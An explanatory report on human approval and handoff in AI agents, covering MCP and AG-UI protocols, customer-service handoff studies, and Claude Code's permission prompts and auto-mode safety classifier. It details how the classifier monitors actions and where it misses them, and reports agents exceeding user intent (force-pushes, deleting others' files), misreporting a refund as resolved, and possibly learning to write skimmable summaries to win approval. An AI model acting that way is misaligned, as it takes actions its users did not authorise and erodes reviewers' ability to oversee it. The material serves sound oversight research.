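A server must never reuse a key within a task, and it should ignore answers to questions that are no longer open. These keys prevent a late approval of $1,200 from being applied to a newer request for $1,800, as the request identifiers do in Temporal's sample agent.

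The server may also accept some answers before others. If it needs the manager's approval and a warehouse employee's confirmation that the coffee machine came back, the manager can answer on Friday and the warehouse employee on Monday. The task stays in `input_required` until both answers arrive.

The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task can still end as `completed`. If the customer withdraws the complaint, the support application should keep checking the task before telling them that no refund will arrive.

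A payment may still go through after its task is marked `cancelled`. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a guide to the C# library, explains that the library marks the task as cancelled and then signals the tool to stop. A final state can't change afterwards, so if the payment is already on its way, the task will show `cancelled` even if the money reaches the customer. The shop therefore has to check with the payment service.

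Each task also has a lifetime, counted from its creation. Once that lifetime ends, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. In one of Model Context Protocol's examples the lifetime is an hour, which would be too short if the task were waiting for a manager who is away until Monday. The server can change the lifetime or leave it unlimited.

The client should save the task identifier in durable storage, because MCP has no request that lists tasks. Chang and McCaffrey removed that request because some servers can't determine which tasks belong to which caller, and a list might reveal one customer's tasks to another. If the support application loses the identifier, it can't find the refund again through the protocol.

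A saved task doesn't guarantee that the tool's code can continue. In the C# library, a tool waiting for an answer stays in the memory of the process that started it, and the answer has to reach that process. If the process restarts before the answer arrives, the database may still show a refund waiting for approval, but no function remains to receive the answer. The shop would need a system such as Temporal behind the tool to resume the code where it stopped.

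### Which mechanism to use

How the client responds depends mainly on when the question arises. If the server needs an answer before it starts the work, it returns `input_required` and the client repeats the call. If the question comes up during a task, the client answers with `tasks/update` without repeating the call.

A server can use both in sequence, but it should finish the first kind of exchange before it creates the task. The refund tool could first ask which of two cards should receive the money, then create a task for the warehouse check and the manager's decision. A wait of several days fits better in a task because the recommended expiry for `requestState` is short, and the client would have to start over once it expired.

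When the approver isn't the user, the server can also leave the task in `working` and send the request through the shop's own approval system, where the manager's login shows who approved.

### AG-UI: a new run carries the answer

The Agent User Interaction Protocol (AG-UI) connects an agent to the application where people use it. It also avoids holding a connection open, but it ends the agent's whole run instead of a single tool call. According to its documentation, the run ends with an "interrupt" outcome that lists the open questions. The application then starts a new run on the same thread, with the answers in a field named `resume`.

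The new run must address every open question at once, so the manager's Friday approval would have to wait for the warehouse's answer on Monday. An MCP task can accept the approval immediately. If nobody answers a question, the application can mark it as cancelled. A refusal counts as an answer, so a manager who says no sends `approved: false` with the status "resolved".

AG-UI requires agents to make a repeated `resume` with the same answer safe but, like MCP, leaves the method to the developer.

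The first run contains the agent's proposed refund of $1,800, and the second contains the manager's decision, any edits and the result. Edited inputs replace the originals completely, so if the manager's form returns only a new amount of $1,200, the order number is lost.

Questions can have an expiry time. AG-UI's draft version 1.0 would require the application to explicitly abandon an expired question before the conversation could continue. The draft leaves the agent's developer to decide what happens to the work.

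## Customer service: passing a conversation from an agent to a person

In a handoff, a person takes over the work from the agent, whereas with MCP and AG-UI, the agent receives the person's answer and continues the work.

Suppose the manager cuts the $1,800 refund to $1,200 because a photograph suggests the customer used the coffee machine. The agent pays $1,200 and explains the decision. The customer replies that the machine never worked and asks for a person. Someone now has to find out what happened, and another approval request wouldn't do that.

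### From the trigger to the return

A handoff can start because the customer asks for a person, company policy puts the request outside the agent's authority, the agent has failed several times, or the agent has little confidence in its own answer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats that last case as a comparison of costs. If a wrong decision would cost the company $600 and an employee's time costs $30, the agent should hand over the case whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. This works only if the agent can estimate that chance. The study found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and that the direction of the error also depends on the subject.

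The case then needs to go to a queue whose employees can do more than the agent could. If only managers can change a refund decision, a general support queue is little use. The shop may also want to exclude the manager who set the $1,200, just as it bars people from approving refunds they proposed. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers before routing them. Its accuracy in classifying cases was up to 30.6% better than the older system's, though the tests used synthetic scenarios.

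*Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design for agents that predict their own failures, lists what the employee should receive: the full conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the handoff. The list doesn't mention promises made to the customer, which matter in a dispute.

| What the employee receives | In the refund dispute | What can happen without it |
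|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The customer says the machine never worked | The customer has to explain everything again |
| Actions already taken | The agent has paid $1,200 | The employee pays $1,800 on top |
| Promises | The agent promised free collection | The employee charges for collection, although the shop may be liable for what its agent said |
| Reason for the handoff | The customer disputes the photograph | The employee repeats the manager's decision |

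Nobody is working on a case until an employee accepts it, but some measures of handoffs overlook this. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as a handoff if it opens a ticket for a specialist or says that a person will be in touch. The reply would still count even if the ticket then sat unread for a week. A process engine's worklist would show whether anyone had claimed the ticket.

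*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found no evidence that any of the three commercial products it examined tests whether the employee who accepts a case has understood it. Microsoft Copilot Studio passes on the conversation and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the employee in the same email thread.

The employee may finish the case or return part of it to the agent. For example, the employee could agree to pay the remaining $600 and let the agent arrange the collection. The agent then needs an update, because its record still shows $1,200 as the final amount.

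### What a summary leaves out

A long conversation takes time to read, so many companies give the next employee a summary. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this at Airbnb. A model wrote short notes during each case, and employees could correct them. The notes mostly helped employees who took over from other employees rather than from an AI agent.

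Pilot sites used the running notes while other sites kept a summary at the end of the conversation. The researchers compared how handling times changed in both groups, from three months before the notes were introduced to one month after. The notes reduced handling time by 3% overall, and by up to 9% in the most complex cases, which involved three or more employees. Customer satisfaction stayed about the same. Airbnb didn't assign employees to the two systems at random, so other changes at the pilot sites may explain part of the difference.

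The researchers also scored whether notes included the customer's problem, the solution and any promises. The model's notes scored 0.871 out of 1 for completeness, against 0.624 for notes written by employees. But promises were hard to grade. When an expert audited 522 cases, the grading model identified 58% of the cases the expert had marked for promises, and human graders identified 33%.

Two studies of transfers between AI agents compare summaries with fuller information more directly, although a person might read the same material differently. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), an agent had to pass on a restriction that blocked further work. None of the restriction was lost when the next agent received it directly, but an auditing model found a loss in 28.3% of 120 trials when a summary left the unresolved approval to the next agent. In the refund example, a summary might turn "a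 manager must approve any further payment" into "consider checking with a manager".

*Handoff Debt* (2026) found a smaller difference when one coding agent took over another's unfinished task. In one set of 75 runs, the second agent solved 56.0% with the full record of earlier work, 53.3% with a summary and 48.0% with only the code. The full record was much longer than the summary and led to two more successful runs.

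For the shop, a summary with a link to the conversation is a reasonable compromise. Payments, promises and restrictions should have their own fields, because a small change in wording can alter what the employee is allowed to do.

### Too often or too late

An agent can hand over cases it could have solved, or keep cases that needed a person. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers need a person, and the agent hands over 120, including 90 of those 100. Its precision is 75%, because 90 of the 120 handoffs were necessary. Its recall is 90%, because it handed over 90 of the 100 customers who needed a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports more than 90% on both measures. Neither measure accounts for delay, so a necessary handoff counts as correct even if it comes after ten unhelpful replies.

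Companies often publish a simpler figure, the share of conversations that never reach a person. Lunar's technology chief said the Nordic bank's share is 80% in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026). That share can include customers who gave up. Lunar also says 70% of these sessions get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when people answered everything. Both figures are the bank's own measurements.

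Counting what the agent writes can also be misleading. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Airbnb's support assistant. One model used to decide what to do and write the reply, so it could offer a handoff in passing. In the new system, one model makes the decisions and a smaller one writes the reply but can't start a handoff.

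In a test on a small share of live traffic, the proportion of replies classed as "hard" escalations fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and "soft" escalations fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The number of actual handoffs stayed roughly the same. The share of customers who solved their problem without a person rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the margin of error ranged from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise.

### A field experiment at Alibaba

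*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to continue without it. The agent handled only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. Supervisors dealt with the rest.

One algorithm checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities and another for signs of frustration. Either could transfer the chat to its supervisor, who could also step in without an alert. A person ended up taking over about 65% of the agent's chats in the main comparison.

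In a case similar to the coffee machine dispute, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The customer was disputing the amount, but the agent checked only that the refund had gone through and replied that there was no problem. A worker then took over, found from the order that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest.

The researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from the start.

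| How the chat reached a person | Chats | Duration | Customers who returned within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert: frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

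Wang and colleagues report the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but these are logarithmic coefficients, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.

Handoffs worked well when the problem was technical. Alerts about frustration tended to come late in the chat. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after these alerts, compared with about 10 after the other handoffs. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions. The researchers suggest that workers put in less effort because they saw little chance of rescuing the conversation, and they recommend earlier handoffs.

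The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, not when a handoff happened. The matching accounted for the customer's first message, but the frustrated group contains only chats that later went badly, while the matched group also contains chats that went well. So some of the drop in ratings would appear even if the timing of the handoff made no difference. Only 446 of the 1,908 chats in that comparison had a rating.

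The experiment also provides little evidence about queues, because each chat already had a supervisor and workers took about 20 seconds on average to answer a message after taking over. A shop whose customers wait an hour for an employee might get worse results. But the agent dates from 2024, and a current one might need fewer handoffs.

### How τ-bench treats a transfer

Developers often test support agents on τ-bench (tau-bench). The benchmark, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy. The agent has a tool for transferring the customer to a person, but the policy allows a transfer "if and only if" the agent's own actions can't handle the request, so it isn't enough for the customer to ask for a person.

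The test compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. A transfer doesn't change the database, so an agent that transfers the customer before making a required change to an order fails the task. If the agent should have refused the request, an unnecessary transfer can get the same score as a refusal.

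*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone support, in which the simulated customer also has to change settings on a phone. Under the phone support policy, the agent must try every possible fix before transferring the customer to a person, but must escalate a locked SIM card. Under the airline policy, even a human employee can't change the number of passengers on a booking, so a transfer for that purpose would achieve nothing.

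When the agent transfers the simulated customer, the conversation ends. Neither benchmark tests whether an employee accepts the case, understands it or resolves it.

Unnecessary transfers seem to be a minor cause of failure, though the evidence is thin. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) examined 11 failures by GPT-5-mini on τ²-bench and found one premature transfer. In four of the other failures, the agent never tried the right fix. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds customers' emotions to the test, lists unnecessary transfers as a separate fault. It found that most failures came from mistakes in carrying out the task rather than in handling the customer's feelings.

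The simulated customers are a weakness of these tests. Barres and colleagues found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of phone-support conversations, although most of these mistakes did not prevent the agent from completing the task. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real people. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench also still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one correct result.

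### Klarna's return to human support

In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million customer service conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

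That December, Fortune (2024) reported that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski had used an AI-generated version of himself to present the company's results, as proof that AI could eventually replace all jobs. In May 2025 he announced that Klarna would recruit staff so customers could always reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna was testing a system in which remote employees log in to work when they choose, and hoped this would replace its few thousand outsourced support workers.

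Siemiatkowski said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. He also thought it was important for the brand that customers know they can talk to a person if they want to.

Siemiatkowski disputed the many headlines that called this a reversal, saying that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Klarna had never relied on AI alone and had kept several thousand human support workers, as heise's *After AI offensive* points out. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports.

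These figures cover volume and cost, but not how many customers asked for a person, how long they waited or whether the employee solved the problem. Under Klarna's promise, a customer who asks for a person should get one even if the agent can handle the request, which the τ-bench policy forbids. A company therefore has to decide whether a customer's request alone justifies a handoff before it can measure whether its agent hands over too often.

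### Taking over a browser

A browser agent operates websites for its user, and its handoffs can last less than a minute. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, had a takeover mode in which the user took control of the browser, entered passwords or payment details, and returned control to the agent. OpenAI said Operator didn't collect or take screenshots of what the user entered during the takeover.

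After the takeover, the agent may be able to do more because the user has signed in to the website, but it still needs approval before it places an order. The user might also have completed the purchase during the takeover, so the agent has to check the page again before it continues. Otherwise, it could order a second coffee machine.

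## Claude Code: what happened when developers were asked to approve each action

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a task in a terminal or code editor, and the agent reads and changes the project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before most actions that could change something. Users approved nearly all of these requests, and in a study for Anthropic, most people approved a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then made an AI classifier the default reviewer on most individual and team plans.

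### The permission prompt

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code can read files freely but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to run a test or delete a folder. The person who approves the action is usually the one who assigned the task, so the program doesn't have to find a reviewer, unlike the shop with its $1,800 refund.

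Approving each action is difficult because there are so many requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) says that a single task, such as reorganising the code that logs users in, can trigger dozens of them. Its survey of 21 production agent systems in April 2026 found that 15 could ask for approval while the agent was running. This count doesn't show how often people use the feature.

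Wang and colleagues reported that none of the 21 systems used a model to check each action against the user's original request. They took this as evidence that agents still need people to make security decisions. But Anthropic had already released a preview of its automatic reviewer, which does much the same thing, and made the reviewer the default four months later.

### What an approval rate can show

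Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures may describe different groups of users, because some developers had switched to automatic review in the meantime.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A developer who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99%, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The rates are almost the same, but only the first developer stops the dangerous actions.

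Claude Code can present a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. But a plan gives a developer more to disagree with, and a rejection may only mean that the developer prefers another design. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that people notice dangers in plans that they would miss in commands.

Developers' settings are better evidence that the prompts bother them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so the agent almost never waited for a person's approval in those sessions.

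### One dangerous command per session

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

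Anthropic also put the same commands to its classifier:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals for each reviewer and for the two groups of commands on which the reviewers disagreed. The other numbers can be found by subtraction. People caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Blocking every command that either people or the classifier refused would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

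Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the research company randomized when each tester saw that command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

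Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from other software or not recognised the danger. If a company only shortened its employees' sessions, they would probably still approve most dangerous commands of this kind.

The test setting may have made people seem less careful than they usually are. The testers were not working on their own projects, had no data to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer might look harder at a command that would delete their own database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

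The test also measured only whether the classifier blocked unsafe commands, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its classifier would have blocked in these sessions. The company had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

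The 13.6% is hard to apply to the shop's manager, who might see three refund requests a week and knows what a coffee machine costs. If the shop lowered its approval limit from $500 to $20, the manager would have many more routine requests to answer and would be in a situation more like the testers'.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work.

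### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, the classifier takes over most of the decisions that users make in Manual mode. Many actions never reach it:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Nobody, because these actions change nothing |
| Editing files inside the project | Usually nobody, because the developer can check the changes later |
| An action that one of the developer's narrow rules allows | Nobody, because the developer has allowed it in advance |
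| Other shell commands, web requests, outside tools, starting another agent, or changing files outside the project | The classifier |
| An action that matches an "ask" rule | The developer |
| An action that matches a "deny" rule | Nobody, because the software always blocks it |

Auto mode ignores permission rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, such as a rule allowing every Python program. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

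The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage examines the same information with written reasoning and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the slower second one.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also leaves out tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

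This protection can leave the classifier without enough information. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier may not know whether the number came from a list of the user's jobs or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for better protection against prompt injection. In its tests, it also found that the classifier did worse when it also saw the agent's explanations and the tool results. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the project, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

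The classifier doesn't accept a vague request as permission for a destructive action. In an example from Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. User permission can't override some rules, including the one against sending private code or passwords to outsiders.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user interface, it stops instead.

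Developers can require human approval for particular actions by writing "ask" rules. For example, a rule can require a prompt before every push to a shared repository, and the classifier can't approve the push in the person's place. A developer can also tell the agent "don't push until I review". The classifier applies this instruction too, but the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

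An "ask" rule for a refund tool would pause the $1,800 payment for approval, but the prompt would go to whoever was running the session, who might not be the manager.

### Published error rates and the new default

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the wider release:

| Test set | What the test measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
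| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified something as consent. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. A person can make the same mistake, but the user who wrote the message knows what they meant.

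In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and recommended it mainly for people who would otherwise turn off the checks. In August, the company argued that the average user isn't that careful, but it still advised people to review risky changes to live systems themselves.

Outside firms also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried it on artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attacks succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks bypassed, so the result was mostly due to the models themselves.

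On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Enterprise customers and developers using Claude through its API or another company's cloud still had to switch auto mode on. Anthropic's documentation lists Manual as the starting mode for runs without a user interface. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

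### When the request leaves out the limits

An independent test produced a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old computing jobs and deleting stored files. Many were vague about which items the agent could touch. One was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs with other numbers and owners.

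The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the researchers' standard, 142 affected items outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Of the 142, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The classifier checked the other 91 and allowed 64, or 70.3%. It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it checked.

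Auto mode made little difference. The agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely with it on and 29.7% with the checks off.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used different actions. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and an employee had refused each one or someone had flagged it afterwards. The independent test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side and made the requests ambiguous. Its miss rate measures how auto mode handles such requests and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would have problems.

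*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The checker in OpenAI's Codex missed 93% of forbidden actions, and the one in Qwen Code missed 80%.

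They also found a reason for the high rates. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The researchers' answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention ownership, so a classifier reading all the available text would have no grounds for blocking the deletion of a colleague's files.

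The researchers then added one sentence stating the limits to each request and had the checkers review the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When the researchers ran the tasks from the beginning with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

Using a more capable model as the checker didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code still missed about as many forbidden actions. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the new model gave no verdict in the second stage, which the software treats as a block. As a result, Claude Code also blocked many more permitted actions.

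The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users who write their own limits may leave out a limit that matters. Even so, the experiment suggests that a company can prevent more mistakes by writing down what the agent may do than by buying a better checker.

These tests also weaken the conclusion that a classifier is simply a better reviewer than a person. Anthropic's testers had to spot clearly dangerous commands in someone else's project. A developer who is asked to approve deleting a colleague's files knows whether the original request was meant to cover them, while the classifier may have no way to find out. That knowledge helps only if the developer reads the approval prompt and the prompt shows who owns the files.

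### From approving to interrupting

Developers can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, before auto mode existed, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

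Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the period from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users step in when they see a problem.

The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that experienced users catch dangerous actions more often. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, it found that users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance no matter who is supervising.

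The agent's own questions are another check. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

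Interruption works best when the developer can undo a mistake, as with most edits to code. It is a poor substitute for approval of the $1,800 refund, because the money may be gone before anyone reacts. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of tool calls from its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Requiring approval only for those calls would produce far fewer prompts than requiring it for every command.

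Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. That approach would also suit Anthropic's business, since each approval prompt slows its product down. The tester study nevertheless supports the narrower point that requiring approval for every action could produce many approvals and very little review.

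### Designing the review around the person

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that reviewers are overloaded, but conclude that developers should redesign approval around what a person needs to judge an action. They argue that developers have so far designed it around what the agent needs to continue.

Their argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A developer who has let an agent write code for months may know the code too poorly to judge a difficult change. In auto mode, a user who hasn't followed the work for an hour might have to take over when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row. Anthropic's tester study doesn't cover that situation, because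 the testers were answering prompts throughout.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's "yes" counts as a sign of good work. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next review worse. They don't show that this has happened in a deployed agent.

They propose changes to both the software and the organisation around it. Several would fit the shop's refunds:

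| Proposal | In the refund | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides before seeing the agent's recommendation | The manager reads the complaint and enters an amount, then sees the agent's $1,800 | Each decision takes longer |
| The reviewer sees related actions together | The manager sees all refunds on the same order at once | The first refund may have to wait |
| Software checks whatever needs no judgment | Code compares the amount with the order total | The check can't assess the photograph |
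| Reviewers regularly do the task without the agent | The manager handles some complaints from start to finish | The shop loses some of the agent's speed |
| The company plants known errors | The manager occasionally gets a test request with the wrong amount | Employees may feel watched |

Planting errors in test refund requests would give the shop a measurement similar to Anthropic's, but for its own managers and its own kind of request. A 97% approval rate on ordinary refunds wouldn't show whether a manager was careful, but approving nine out of ten test refunds would show that the manager was missing errors. The shop would have to make sure that no test request could trigger a real payment.

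One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a longer plan is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues consider these useful but insufficient, because people rarely study each explanation closely and a wrong one can mislead them.

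They base their proposals mostly on research into other kinds of automation and don't test them on coding agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce mistakes. Claude Code's users have shown the same preference by writing rules that remove the prompts. Unlike shop managers, whose employer can require them to use an inconvenient check, developers can switch one off on their own computers.

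Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that agents should stop asking for approval of every small action, but they differ on how to use the attention this saves. Anthropic's customers leave agents running for hours, sometimes overnight, and review the finished work. Mitchell and colleagues would use part of that attention for slower decisions and for practice without the agent, and would add a second reviewer for actions with serious consequences. The right number of requests also depends on how serious each mistake would be, which mathematical models of when to ask are designed to take into account.

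If a company records how long each manager spends on a request, it could use those records to judge performance, and managers might then leave the page open to look thorough. Mitchell and colleagues recognise both problems but leave open how to solve them. They recommend removing targets that reward quick approval. A shop that pays its managers by the number of refunds they process encourages the carelessness that its test requests are meant to detect.

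## Deciding which actions to ask about, and how often

Every approval request takes a reviewer's time and attention, so a company has to decide which actions justify one. The simplest method is to weigh the loss a request is likely to prevent against that time and attention.

### The expected-loss rule

Under this rule, the program asks for approval when

```
p × d × L > c
```

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

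As an invented example, suppose 4% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong, the manager catches 80% of those, and each request costs the shop $5. If a wrong refund loses the whole amount, asking about the $1,800 refund prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.8 × $1,800, or $57.60, so it is worthwhile. Asking about a $20 refund prevents an expected loss of only 64 cents, so the agent should pay it without asking. The break-even refund is about $156. With the same error and detection rates, the shop's $500 limit would make sense only if each request cost $16.

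Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies similar reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut estimated from each email how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It did nothing if the likelihood was below one threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. Horvitz noted that a designer who picks such thresholds by hand still relies on an implicit estimate of benefits and drawbacks, as the shop does with its $500.

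*Act or Escalate?* compares a $600 mistake with $30 of an employee's time. This is the same rule with d set to 1, which assumes the employee never makes a mistake.

### When more requests prevent less

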